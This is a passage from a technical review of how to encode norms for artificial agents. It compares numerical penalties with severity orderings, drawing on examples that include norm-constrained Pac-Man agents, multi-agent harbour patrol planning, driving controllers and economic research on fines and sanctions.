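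They combined four rules into six norm bases, their term for the sets of norms that an agent is subject to:

- **Vegan:** Do not eat ghosts.
- **Permission:** Eating the blue ghost is allowed. With the vegan rule, this makes the agent a "vegetarian" that may eat the blue ghost but not the orange one.
- **Hungry:** Eat a ghost before your score reaches 100.
- **Penalty:** If you eat a ghost, give up a turn.

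The hungry rule has priority over the vegan rule, and the penalty rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation.

The agents again learn with a penalty for each violation, but computing the penalties from a strict priority order wasn't feasible in this game, so Neufeld and colleagues searched for them. For each norm base, they ran 100 trials with penalties between 50 and 5,000. In each trial, they trained five agents, had each play 1,000 games, and scored the results as follows:

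average game score ÷ highest possible score + the sum over all norms of b^w × (1 − average violations ÷ highest possible violations)

Here w is the norm's rank, with larger numbers for more important norms, and two norms may share a rank. The base b, which isn't itself a penalty, determines how strictly the search follows the ranking and affects which penalties it selects. A very large b approaches a strict ordering, while b = 1 gives every norm the same weight as the game score. Neufeld and colleagues used b = 10.

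For example, in the set that combines the hungry rule with the vegetarian rules, the hungry rule has a weight of b² and the ban on eating the orange ghost a weight of b. The agent can break the hungry rule once per game and, judging by the reported violation rates, can eat the orange ghost at most twice. With b = 10, breaking the hungry rule in one more game out of 100 adds the same penalty as eating 20 more orange ghosts in those 100 games. With b = 2, it adds the same penalty as eating four more. Once b is above 100, even an agent that stopped eating orange ghosts couldn't make up for one more breach of the hungry rule per 100 games.

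After the search, Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 new agents with the selected penalties and had each play 10,000 games. The table gives the results for the learning algorithm used in each search.

| Norm base | Average violations per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegetarian | 0.05 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Hungry | 0.06 | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry and vegan | hungry 0.04, vegan 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
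| Hungry and vegetarian | hungry 0.17, vegetarian 0.21 | 89% | 1,223 |
| Hungry, vegan and penalty | hungry 0.03, vegan 1.10, penalty 0.003 | 90% | 1,030 |

Without any norms, agents trained with the two algorithms broke the hungry rule in 65% and 73% of games, and about half of the ghosts they ate were orange.

The results for the hungry and vegan rules are close to ideal. An agent can't obey both rules, and the hungry rule has priority, so the agent should eat exactly one ghost. It ate more than one in 5.6% of games, and in 1.6% it ate a ghost and still broke the hungry rule. But when Neufeld and colleagues used the same penalties with the other learning algorithm, the agents broke the hungry rule in 41% of games, hardly ever ate a ghost, and won 18% of their games. So penalties that produce the intended priority with one algorithm may not do so with another.

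The search also has limits. For the hungry and vegetarian rules, another set of penalties did better on both with the same algorithm, reducing violations to 0.08 and 0.05 per game. This suggests that the main set was some way from the best available. When the agents learned from images of the screen, training on the norm bases that combined the hungry rule with others didn't produce good policies. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay between when the agent fails to eat a ghost and when it receives the penalty.

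### A larger base

To find out how much the choice of b matters, Neufeld and colleagues rescored the trials for the hungry and vegetarian rules with other values of b. As b increased, the best-scoring penalties led to slightly fewer breaches of the hungry rule and considerably more of the vegetarian rule. The game score also rose, presumably because orange ghosts are worth points. Neufeld and colleagues conclude that relaxing the strict ordering can give much better results overall.

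These two rules are compatible, since eating the blue ghost satisfies both. But the game involves chance, and the orange ghost may be the only one within reach, so the agent has to trade one rule off against the other. The experiment therefore tests a small version of the garage problem, in which slightly lowering the risk of breaking the more important norm requires many more breaches of the less important one.

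It shows that this can happen outside a philosopher's example, but one game can't show how often. The evidence is also indirect, because the trials came from a search for good penalties at b = 10. A search at b = 100 might have found penalties that were better for both norms. Anyone who thinks the hungry rule has strict priority will reply that a slightly lower risk of breaking it is what they wanted. Calling the other result better overall assumes that enough breaches of the lesser norm can outweigh a small increase in breaches of the greater one.

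That is easy to accept in Pac-Man, because what happens to the ghosts doesn't matter. With other norms, the weakened ordering lets violations of minor norms add up to outweigh a more serious violation, which a severity order was meant to prevent. If b = 10, a norm has ten times the weight of a norm one rank below it, so breaking eleven lower norms as often as possible carries a larger total penalty than breaking the higher norm as often as possible. A designer who adds an eleventh minor rule may therefore reverse the agent's priorities.

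The scoring rule also divides the number of violations by the maximum possible number, which can make a single grave violation look trivial. Suppose an agent could commit up to 100 murders and drop up to 1,000 pieces of litter, and murder ranks one level above littering. With b = 10, one murder gets the same penalty as 100 pieces of litter.

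## What planning with an ordering costs

Neufeld and colleagues searched for penalties in Pac-Man because computing them from a strict priority order wasn't feasible. A planner can also use the ordering directly, by minimising the expected time spent at the worst severity level before it considers the next. Gasparini and colleagues built such a planner for the harbour. The hardest part of its task is coordinating agents that see different things, which would be hard under any reward system.

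### A team with partial views

Their model is called an N-Dec-POMDP, short for normative decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Gasparini and colleagues first proposed it in a two-page paper in 2016. At each time step:

1. Each agent chooses an action, knowing only what it has done and observed so far.
2. The state changes, with probabilities that depend on the current state and on everyone's actions.
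3. Each agent makes its own observation, which may be wrong or incomplete.
4. The team receives one shared reward, which depends on the severity level of the state.

The run ends after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. The rewards are the powers of ε described earlier, so a run's total reward in effect lists how many steps the team spent on each level.

The drone may see a boat that the helicopter has missed, or the other way round, so a good policy for the drone depends on what the helicopter has probably seen. The policy may also involve chance. For example, a drone that sees one boat might usually keep watching, assuming the helicopter will go, and occasionally intercept the boat itself.

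Even a simple agent with three actions and two possible observations has a huge number of policies. Over 20 steps, a policy must assign an action to each of 1,048,575 observation histories, and the number of ways to do this has about half a million digits. Finding a joint policy that is even close to the best is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time. Gasparini and colleagues point out that severity levels don't make the problem any easier.

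Planning is much easier for a single agent that always knows the current state. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) solves this problem one objective at a time, allowing a little slack on the earlier ones. With 15 levels, the planner solves about 15 ordinary planning problems. If the designer wants to compare runs by their single worst moment, the state must also include how bad the worst moment so far has been, which could multiply the number of states in the harbour by 15.

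### One program for each level

For the team, Gasparini and colleagues adapt an existing planner by Wu, Zilberstein and Chen that works backwards from the last step:

1. For the last step, a policy is just one action for each agent.
2. A heuristic selects situations that the team is likely to face one step earlier.
3. For each combination of actions, the planner builds a candidate policy. The agents take these actions, and each then picks one of the later policies according to what it observes. A linear program, which finds the best values for a set of variables under linear constraints, sets the probabilities of these choices. It does this for one agent at a time, until no agent can improve the result alone.
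4. The planner keeps the best two candidates and moves back another step.

The planner keeps only two candidates, so its running time grows in proportion to the horizon. But it may discard a candidate needed for the best policy, so the quality of the resulting policy is not guaranteed.

The linear program in step 3 normally maximises a single number. One way to adapt it is to combine the levels into one number with a large base. The other is to solve a series of programs. The first minimises the expected number of steps on level 15. The next does the same for level 14 without letting level 15 get worse, and so on down the levels.

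Suppose there are three ways to continue, with these expected numbers of steps on each level:

| Option | Level 11 | Level 6 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.5 | 4 |

The program for level 11 rules out A. The program for level 6 then selects C, so the program for level 3 cannot change the choice.

The version that Gasparini and colleagues tested is greedy. It stops at the first level on which the team can't avoid spending time, with 0.001 expected steps as the cut-off. In this example it would stop after level 11 and might return either B or C. They expect to lose little from this, because the worst levels usually leave only a few candidates. The planner also compares finished candidates on every level, which catches some of the poor choices. (Their printed pseudocode stops when the value of a level is positive. This never happens, because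 no reward is above zero, so a programmer should follow the description in the text.)

### Planning for the worst situations

The planner saves more time by being selective about the situations in step 2. It first works out how well the team could do if every agent saw everything, which gives each state an expected future cost. It then simulates runs to estimate each state's probability, multiplies that by the state's cost, and plans only for states where the result is worse than a threshold. Gasparini and colleagues call this the most-critical-states heuristic.

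For instance, a state with probability 0.01 that leads to an expected 0.5 steps on level 15 contributes 0.005 steps on that level. A state with probability 0.6 that leads to 2 steps on level 2 contributes 1.2 steps there. The planner may drop the second state, although it is 60 times more likely, because no amount of time on level 2 outweighs time on level 15.

A team that planned only for such states might behave carelessly in common situations where little can go wrong. In the experiment, Gasparini and colleagues combined the heuristic with a second one, which samples states that agents reach by acting at random.

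### Two hours or 54 minutes

The experiments tested the planner on three versions of the harbour, with a horizon of 20 steps and 20 repetitions of each condition. At each step, a boat outside the restricted area enters with probability 0.11, and a boat inside leaves with probability 0.3. The table gives the mean planning time in seconds.

| Harbour | Single program, standard heuristic | Single program, critical states | Greedy series, standard heuristic | Greedy series, critical states |
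|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, 3 boats | 32 | 27 | 31 | 24 |
| 3 agents, 2 boats | 185 | 147 | 112 | 80 |
| 3 agents, 3 boats | 7,609 | 5,376 | 4,985 | 3,236 |

In the hardest case, the greedy series and the new heuristic together cut the mean time from 7,609 seconds (just over two hours) to 3,236 (54 minutes). But a third boat makes the three-agent planner roughly 40 times slower, whichever method it uses, so these savings would offset little of the extra time needed for a larger harbour.

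Gasparini and colleagues report no significant difference in policy quality (p = 1.000), which is hard to reconcile with their averages. With three agents and two boats, the single program scored −3.68 × 10⁻²⁰ with the standard heuristic and a better −2.69 × 10⁻²⁰ with the new one, a gap more than 100 times the standard deviations. In the hardest case, the fastest method scored about 2% worse than the slowest. These differences may not matter in practice, but it's difficult to tell because the paper doesn't convert the scores into boats missed or norms broken. Random policies scored between −0.24 and −0.91, far worse than the planned ones.

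All four planners in the experiment used the severity ordering. Gasparini and colleagues didn't test a planner with ordinary penalties, such as 10 for a missed boat and 1 for an exposed drone, to compare how many violations each team committed. The results therefore aren't evidence that the ordering leads to better behaviour than penalties would.

These results are better evidence about computing time. The single program with the standard heuristic was the slowest of the four, and it is close to what a penalty planner would run, since it maximises one number. This suggests that using the order directly need not be slower than adding up penalties. But the greedy series skips most of the levels when it stops early, and Gasparini and colleagues give no times for a series that optimises every level.

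### Ten plans a second

An hour may be acceptable for planning a patrol in advance, but a car has to replan continually. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* describes a prototype from Torc Robotics that replans ten times a second. The prototype sorts its rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency) and makes the penalty for each tier orders of magnitude larger than the penalty for the next.

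The engineers decided against solving one tier after another because several solves per cycle would take too long. Their single solve took 28 milliseconds at the median and 104 at most. Four solves at 28 milliseconds each would take 112, more than the 100 available. They acknowledge that their weights only bias the car towards the more important rules, so a large enough gain on a lower tier can still outweigh a violation on a higher one. The penalty also grows with the square of the violation, so a tiny intrusion into a safety margin adds almost no penalty. They accepted this because squaring made the solver more reliable.

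Solving tier by tier is sometimes fast enough. The same paper cites controllers for whole robot bodies that do it about a thousand times a second or faster. But each tier in those controllers is a quadratic program, which is much easier to solve than the car's problem.

### Two breaches at once

A planner that uses severity levels also follows rankings that the designer never chose. As we saw, a team that breaks two unranked, unrelated norms in the same state ranks below one that breaks them in successive states. The effect can be much larger over a whole run. Exposing the drone is on level 2, and exposing it while it is off its post is on level 3. Because the planner minimises time on level 3 first, it would leave the drone exposed for all 20 steps to avoid a single step in which the drone is both exposed and off its post.

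The earlier defence, that the levels limit the possible consequences of violations, applies here if a drone is in more danger when it is exposed and off its post. But Gasparini and colleagues admit that a higher level doesn't always mean more serious consequences.

They also describe an alternative reward that removes the anomaly by counting breaches at each level, so two breaches receive the same total penalty whether they occur together or separately.

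The drawback of any such count is that it weakens contrary-to-duty norms somewhat. In the harbour, the designer could probably fix this by ranking O4 above O3, just as O2 already ranks above O1. Any number of steps with a reported boat would then be better than one step with an unreported boat, as is already the case under the severity levels.

Flattening is sometimes harmless. Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025), in *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, use the same method to rank outcomes for a delivery drone that faces a hostile one. Starting with the best rank, the planner checks whether the drone can guarantee an outcome of that rank whatever its opponent does, then tries the next. The time required grows with the square of the game's size and in proportion to the number of ranks.

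Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that incomparable outcomes can get different ranks. But they prove that no other strategy is better by the drone's preferences than the one the planner finds, when each strategy is judged by its worst possible outcomes. Under this very cautious standard, a strategy with a 1% chance of the worst rank is treated the same as one with a 90% chance.

### Policies that the order leaves unranked

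A planner can avoid flattening by returning every undominated policy, meaning every policy that no other policy beats, but somebody then has to choose one. If a team must break either O1 or O5 at each of 20 steps, it can end up with any of 21 combinations of breaches, from 20 of O1 to 20 of O5, and the severity order ranks none of them above another. With five unranked norms instead of two, there are 10,626 combinations.

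Uncertain outcomes add another difficulty, because a partial order over outcomes doesn't determine an order over policies. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) studies three ways to derive an order over policies. The table uses probabilities from one of the paper's examples, but replaces its lettered outcomes with harbour outcomes.

| Policy | All norms kept | Only O1 broken | Only O5 broken | O3 broken |
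|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The "weak" order compares policies by their chances of doing at least as well as each possible outcome. Policy A has a 0.3 chance of full obedience, and B has none. Both have a 0.5 chance of doing at least as well as breaking only O1, and a 0.3 chance of doing at least as well as breaking only O5. The order therefore ranks A above B, even though A lets the boat through half the time.

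The "weak*" order compares policies by their chances of avoiding each outcome and everything worse. It ranks B above A because B has a 0.8 chance of avoiding a breach of O3, A has only a 0.5 chance, and their other chances are equal. The "strong" order includes both kinds of comparison and leaves the two policies unranked. A designer who leaves some outcomes incomparable must still decide how to treat risk, and in this example that decision reverses the ranking.

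Rahmani and colleagues prove that standard software for problems with several objectives can find undominated policies under any of the three orders. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) trains one policy that takes a list of preference weights as an input, so the user can choose a trade-off later but must still choose numerical weights. In the paper's small test problem, planning with weighted sums found only policies at the corners of the range of possible results.

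If the designer has a priority order, computing the whole undominated set is wasteful. *LPPG-RL* (2025) points out that picking the lexicographically best policy from that set requires a dense and accurate sample of it, which gets harder to obtain as the number of objectives grows. For the same reason, *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences* (2025) applies the order during the route search rather than afterwards.

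A designer with only a partial order can add priorities until the remaining choice is manageable. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) allows this in games where each vehicle has its own partially ordered objectives. As in a rulebook, adding a priority keeps every existing strict preference, so the undominated set can shrink but never grow.

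Another approach is to replace the partial order with several penalty schedules, like the two that reproduce the harbour's order. Fewer schedules mean fewer objectives for the planner, but *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that finding the smallest set of utility functions for a finite partial order is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. This hardly matters with five norms. The paper also notes that practical systems for learning from people's comparisons discard samples where the options are incomparable.

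Recent methods for training language models use both kinds of order. In *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026), one response is better than another only if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more. Training uses only the pairs that this subset-inclusion order ranks. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a complete priority order. Its method sends each response to the specialist model for the most important objective on which the response falls short. It then adjusts that specialist's corrections where they conflict with those of a higher-priority specialist.

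### Planning tools that accept preferences

Existing software gives a designer several options, most of which assume that actions have predictable results. The standard input language for planning programs is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. In 2005, Alfonso Gerevini and Derek Long extended it with preferences, which are conditions that a plan is allowed to break. The designer still has to supply a numerical formula for the planner to optimise, typically a weighted sum of the violations, so this is a penalty method.

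Meghyn Bienvenu, Christian Fritz and Sheila McIlraith developed a planning language in 2006 that can rank preferences lexicographically instead. Gasparini and colleagues object that the language does not account for how often a plan breaks each constraint, and that neither approach supports contrary-to-duty norms.

Answer set programming is a more flexible alternative, in which the programmer describes what counts as a solution and a solver searches for one. Each soft rule can have a weight and a priority level, which the solver combines as the shopping robot does, so a designer can enter such a scheme almost as written.

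The asprin extension, which Gerhard Brewka, James Delgrande, Javier Romero and Torsten Schaub presented in 2015, handles partial orders. It finds one solution, then repeatedly looks for a better one until there is none. The last solution is undominated, and the designer sees the other undominated solutions only if they ask for them.

Answer set programming can also help an agent that is already trained. In *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, Adam and Eiter use it to plan around norm violations, because adding a rule after training could otherwise mean retraining the agent.

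## What a norm designer has to specify

*Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) lists six components of a norm: the condition that activates it, the condition that deactivates it, what counts as fulfilling or violating it, a deadline, a way to repair a violation, and a punishment. Its example is a rule against littering on a plaza, which applies to people from when they enter until they leave. Someone who drops litter can repair the violation by picking it up, and a second norm imposes a fine only if they don't do so in time.

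A designer can fill in all six components without deciding how bad littering is compared with anything else. The work of making that comparison differs a lot between penalties and severity orders.

### Numbers and comparisons

A designer who uses penalties for n norms has to choose n numbers on a common scale. A designer who uses a severity order states only the comparisons they are willing to assert, at most one for each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs. The harbour example requires five numbers or at most ten comparisons. Censi and colleagues estimated 200 rules for Massachusetts, which would require 200 numbers or up to 19,900 comparisons.

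The order takes less work to specify than this suggests, because some comparisons follow from others. The harbour's order needs only four statements (O3 and O4 above O2, and O2 above O1 and O5), which rank eight of the ten pairs. A designer who can rank any two of the 200 rules can sort them all in at most 1,345 comparisons using merge sort. Gaps in the order take more work, because leaving two rules unranked implies little about other pairs. A designer who ranks only a few pairs may have to look at nearly all 19,900 to be sure that every gap is deliberate.

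Choosing penalties takes more thought than their number suggests, because each pair determines how many violations of one rule count as much as one violation of the other. A designer who chooses 200 penalties also accepts 19,900 of these exchange rates, probably without looking at most of them.

### A sixth norm for the harbour

Suppose the commander adds O6, the ban on radio transmissions, and the team also has a slower way to send reports. The existing penalties are 10 each for O3 and O4, 4 for O2, and 1 each for O1 and O5.

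The designer using penalties gives O6 a penalty of 2 and changes nothing else. This is quick, but it implies that eleven transmissions are worse than letting one boat through without a report, which breaks both O3 and O4. Transmitting also reveals the drone's location, which breaks O5 and brings the total penalty to 3. If the designer chose 2 because transmissions reveal the sender's position, the same danger is penalised twice.

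The designer using a severity order can start in the middle, by asking whether a transmission (O6) is worse than leaving the area unwatched (O2). Suppose it isn't. O6 ranks below O2, and therefore below O3 and O4 too. The designer then compares O6 with O1 and O5, and decides that a transmission is worse than exposing the drone, because it may expose the whole team, but can't decide how it compares with taking the drone off watch. The designer has answered two of the three questions, which adds two statements to the order, and it now ranks 12 of the 15 pairs.

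The new statements change the severity levels but not how the original five norms compare. With a boat in the area, there are now 36 violation sets instead of 18, on 27 levels instead of 15. The states in which somebody intercepts the boat used to occupy levels 1 to 5, and now occupy levels 1 to 9. A program that still checks that the team stays at or below level 5 will now reject a team that intercepts the boat but leaves the area unwatched. A designer who imitates the levels with powers of 21 also has to recompute the weights. The largest rises from 21¹³ to 21²⁵ (about 10³³), so it no longer fits in a 64-bit integer.

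### Two lesser breaches and one graver one

Suppose breaking norm a is worse than breaking b or c alone, but breaking b and c together is worse than breaking a. Penalties of 3 for a and 2 each for b and c can express this, but an order over single norms can't. Gasparini and colleagues leave a notation for ranking sets of norms directly to future work, and such a notation could produce cycles.

A cycle can arise in the harbour example. The designer ranks a transmission (O6) as worse than exposing the drone (O5). Suppose the commander considers exposure worse when the drone is off its post (O1), so {O1, O5} is worse than {O1, O6}. Both opinions are reasonable. But the violation-set order ignores the shared O1 and compares only O5 with O6, which makes {O1, O6} worse. If a program accepts both rankings, each set is worse than the other.

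The program could give priority to the more specific statement. This removes the cycle, but a longer one appears if somebody later adds a norm O7 that ranks between O5 and O6. {O1, O6} is then worse than {O1, O7}, which is worse than {O1, O5}, which the commander has declared worse than {O1, O6}. Checking every pair of violation sets by hand is also impractical, since six norms have 64 possible sets and 2,016 pairs.

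A simpler solution is to write a separate norm for the combination, such as "the drone must not be exposed while it is off its post", and rank it between O2 and the two gravest norms. Breaking O1 and O5 together also breaks this norm, which makes the combination worse than {O1, O6}, as the commander wanted. The proof that the order has no cycles still applies. But the new norm makes one step with the drone exposed and off its post worse than any number of steps with nobody watching. A commander who thinks that violation is worse than one step with nobody watching but better than three still needs numerical penalties.

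### Where the judgements come from

The designer also needs some basis for the numbers or rankings. Tummala and Inclezan adopted their scale of 1 to 3 points "solely to illustrate the framework", and expect experts in ethics and traffic regulation to set the penalties in practice. Seven of their traffic rules have penalties, with ten values in total, and six of those are the maximum of 3. Because so many values are at the maximum, they needed an extra value of 50, which they say can also change with the domain. Their experiments show how an agent uses the penalties it is given, but don't provide evidence that these penalties are right.

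Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, propose justifying such choices by the values that norms serve, such as health, liberty or wealth. They build on value-based argumentation, which works roughly like this:

1. The designer records whether each possible change in the world promotes a value, demotes it or leaves it alone.
2. The agent uses these records to construct arguments for and against its actions.
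3. An ordering of the values, called an audience, determines which attacks succeed. One argument defeats another only if its value ranks at least as high as the other's.
4. The agent acts on the arguments that survive.

Suppose the drone has one argument for intercepting a boat, which protects the harbour, and one for staying hidden, which protects the drone. For an audience that puts the harbour first, the argument for staying hidden can't defeat the argument for intercepting. That audience has a reason to rank O3 above O5, and anyone who disagrees can say which value they would put first. Ranking values may also take less work than ranking rules, because 200 rules might serve only ten values, and ten values have 45 pairs.

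This doesn't settle every choice. Intercepting a boat and watching the area both protect the harbour, so the arguments for them defeat each other. Value-based argumentation guarantees a single set of acceptable arguments only if no such cycle occurs within one value. The labels also don't record how much an action promotes a value, so they can't show that letting a boat through harms the harbour more than a moment without surveillance. Bench-Capon and Modgil accept that a complete model may need to combine qualitative and quantitative reasoning. Their method also still requires somebody to decide which orderings of values are acceptable.

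### Fines that people treat as prices

So far, we have assumed that the agent adopts its designer's view of which violations are worse. A self-interested agent may not care, and will obey only if doing so serves its own aims. For such an agent, the designer also has to specify sanctions.

Becker treated a punishment as the price of an offence. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter instead distinguished a price, which people pay to do something permitted, such as using a parking space, from a sanction, which is a penalty for doing something forbidden. A price can rise smoothly with the amount of an activity, but a sanction makes the cost jump at the line between permitted and forbidden behaviour. Cooter recommended prices when officials can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is desirable, and sanctions when they know how people should behave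 but can't easily measure the harm.

A norm designer who knows what each minute of delay costs a hospital can penalize delivery robots by the minute. In other cases, the designer may know only that robots must not open patients' files without need. That is enough to write a prohibition, but it provides no obvious numerical penalty for breaking it.

In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied what happens when a fine replaces an informal rule. They observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. From the fifth week, six of the centres fined parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those six centres rose over the next few weeks to about twice their previous level, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine in the 17th week. Late arrivals did not rise similarly at the four centres without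 a fine.

One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine let them buy the extra time instead. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents hadn't known what the centre would do about repeated lateness, and learned from the fine that the consequences were mild. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of about 1,400 shekels per child, so the experiment doesn't show that a large fine would have failed. The experiment also matters less for artificial agents that only maximise a reward, because they have no guilt for a fine to displace and weigh every penalty against the gain from breaking the rule from the start.

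### Sanctions for the next offence

A sanction also affects which offence an agent commits. George Stigler, in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970), pointed out that a thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 may as well steal $5,000. The larger theft must carry a harsher punishment than the smaller one if the law is to discourage it. Economists call this marginal deterrence.

Suppose a delivery robot can gain $12 by using a bus lane or $15 by driving on the pavement. If the fine is $10 for either, it drives on the pavement and keeps $5 instead of $2. If the fine for the pavement rises to $20, it uses the bus lane. A designer can use a severity order to decide which fine should be larger. But to make the robot prefer the bus lane, the pavement fine must be more than $3 higher, and that figure depends on the robot's gains rather than the severity of the offences.

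Once an agent is certain to receive the maximum punishment, further offences add nothing to its punishment. If a city is certain to revoke a company's licence because one of its robots has injured somebody, the threat of revocation no longer gives the company a reason to keep its other robots off the pavement. Radha Iyengar found some evidence of this effect in a 2008 study of California's "three strikes" law, which could impose 25 years to life for a third felony even if it was fairly minor. She estimated that the law reduced offending by people with two strikes, but made the crimes they committed more likely to be violent. A designer who wants to deter a second grave violation should therefore keep some punishment in reserve, even if the first violation seems to deserve the maximum.

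### Whether an order can deter

An agent can respond to sanctions without assigning them numerical values. *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presents a programming language for agents that weigh their goals against sanctions and deadlines. The programmer supplies a relation pref(x, y), which is true when x has a higher priority than y. Goals, obligations and prohibitions are ranked together, and each norm takes its priority from its sanction.

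Alechina and colleagues give the example of a researcher who has promised to review papers for a major conference and some workshops. Late reviews damage the researcher's reputation, more so at the conference, but a family emergency may still cause the researcher to miss the conference deadline. Alechina and colleagues point out that we may be unable to say whether one late conference review is as bad as two late workshop reviews. They still assume that the agent would rather avoid a higher-priority sanction than any number of lower-priority ones, because the agent's deliberation becomes intractable without this assumption. Gasparini and colleagues cite this paper when they criticise models that represent severity through sanctions, but Alechina and colleagues don't add sanctions together.

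So an order can deter violations, but only if it is the agent's own. Alechina and colleagues describe a "selfish" agent that ranks all its goals above its obligations. Neither the designer's ranking of violations nor a sanction the agent ranks below its goals will deter it.

Uncertain detection is harder to handle without numbers. Suppose an agent gains $6 from a violation, and the monitor catches one violation in four. The fine has to exceed $24 to deter an agent that maximises its expected earnings. If the sanction is blacklisting instead, the designer may know that the agent would rather lose $6 than be on the list, but can't work out from that whether a one-in-four chance of blacklisting is enough to deter it. An agent with strict priorities would avoid even a tiny chance of blacklisting, but the designer would then be relying on the same kind of priorities that keep the self-driving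 car in its garage.

### Fitting sanctions to the agents

In mechanism design, economists look for rules under which self-interested people produce a desired result. Bulling and Dastani applied this approach to norms in *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design* (2011) and developed it further in *Norm-based mechanism design* (2016). They model the environment as a game in which the agents' combined actions determine what happens next. They then add norms and sanctions and check whether these enforce the behaviour the designer wants when the agents follow their own preferences.

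Suppose two robots from rival companies can take a shortcut through a hospital ward. A robot that goes through alone saves $4, but if both try, they block each other and lose $2 each. Without a norm, each will go whenever it expects the other to stay out. A $5 fine keeps both out. But if one of them starts carrying urgent samples and the shortcut becomes worth $8 to it, it will pay the fine and go. The designer therefore needs to know at least the most the shortcut could be worth to each robot. Neither a severity order nor a penalty that reflects only the harm to patients contains this information.

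*Norm-based mechanism design* includes a specification language for implementing such environments. It also finds that the verification problems have high computational complexity, though no higher than expected from related problems.

Designers may not know the agents' preferences well enough to get the sanctions right in advance. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2020), in *Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems*, also point out that agents in uncertain environments interact unpredictably, so it is hard to write norms that achieve the system's objectives in every situation. They revise the sanctions while the system is running. An earlier version of the work, *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (2019), describes the method:

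1. The system monitors whether agents obey each norm and whether it is meeting its objectives.
2. A Bayesian network, which represents how the probabilities of different events depend on each other, learns how obedience affects the objectives.
3. A search procedure uses the network and some knowledge of the agents' preferences to choose a new sanction.
4. The system enforces the new sanction and continues monitoring.

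In a traffic simulator, the two search procedures in the 2019 paper settled on a revision faster than procedures that didn't use this information. This supports learning from how agents behave, at least in simulation, but it isn't evidence for penalties over severity orders, because the experiment compared ways of revising sanctions. The later paper *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* uses records of a system's behaviour to revise the prohibitions themselves.

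A sanction that a system has tuned in this way doesn't measure severity. The fine for speeding might end up larger than the fine for dangerous overtaking because more drivers are tempted to speed. The designer also has to choose the objectives. If one is to reduce crashes and another is to shorten journeys, somebody must decide how to trade them off, which again requires comparing harms.

### Why shared norms are often categorical

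When several parties have to enforce a norm together, they may find it easier to agree on a category than on an amount. In *Why norms are categorical*, Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues (2018) ask why governments treat the use of chemical weapons as a reason for sanctions, even though other weapons can kill far more civilians. They argue that a government wants to impose sanctions only if it expects others to join in.

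In one model, two witnesses separately decide whether to punish an offender. In a numerical example, each gets a payoff of 4 if both punish or neither does. If only one punishes, that witness gets 0 and the other gets 2. Punishing is then worthwhile only if the chance that the other will punish is above two-thirds.

Suppose the norm is to punish any government that kills more than 1% of its civilians, and each of two witnesses has a slightly inaccurate private estimate. A witness whose estimate is just above 1% thinks there is about a 50% chance that the other's is below 1%. The expected payoff is 2 for punishing and 3 for holding back, so the witness holds back. The other witness reasons in the same way, which raises the threshold they act on. The same problem arises at the new threshold, and so on until nobody punishes anyone. With payoffs that make punishing less risky, the threshold falls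 instead until everyone always punishes. In computer simulations of this process, the threshold norm also collapsed to one extreme or the other.

A norm against chemical weapons doesn't unravel like this. Suppose a government uses them with probability 0.2, and each of two witnesses runs a test that is wrong 5% of the time. A witness with a positive result thinks there is a 79% chance that the other witness's test is also positive, which is high enough to punish. After a negative result the chance is only about 6%, so neither witness is ever close to indifferent between punishing and not punishing.

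Severity levels fall between these two cases. With ten levels of harm and errors of up to one level, a threshold can survive if the confidence a witness needs is between one-third and two-thirds. With 20 levels and errors of up to two, the range narrows to between 0.4 and 0.6. The size of the errors matters more here than the number of levels, since 100 levels with errors of up to one level would give the same range as ten. This supports using a few broad levels that observers rarely confuse, and counts against a scale like the harbour's 15 levels if several observers have to judge them separately.

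The model offers less support for strict priority between the levels, because witnesses who agree on a category can attach any fine to it and add up the fines. It does suggest a problem with a rule that treats, say, more than 50 robberies as worse than a murder, because witnesses with different private counts would disagree near the threshold. Hoffman and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why people treat rights as immune to trade-offs. A norm that allows torture whenever it prevents more suffering than it causes depends on a continuous quantity, so people can't easily enforce it together.

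The problem disappears when the witnesses share their information or one authority enforces the norm alone. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which sues companies whose pollution exceeds a threshold. An artificial agent with one designer and one monitor is usually in this position, as is a team that plans together from a shared reward. For these agents, nothing in the model favors categories over amounts.

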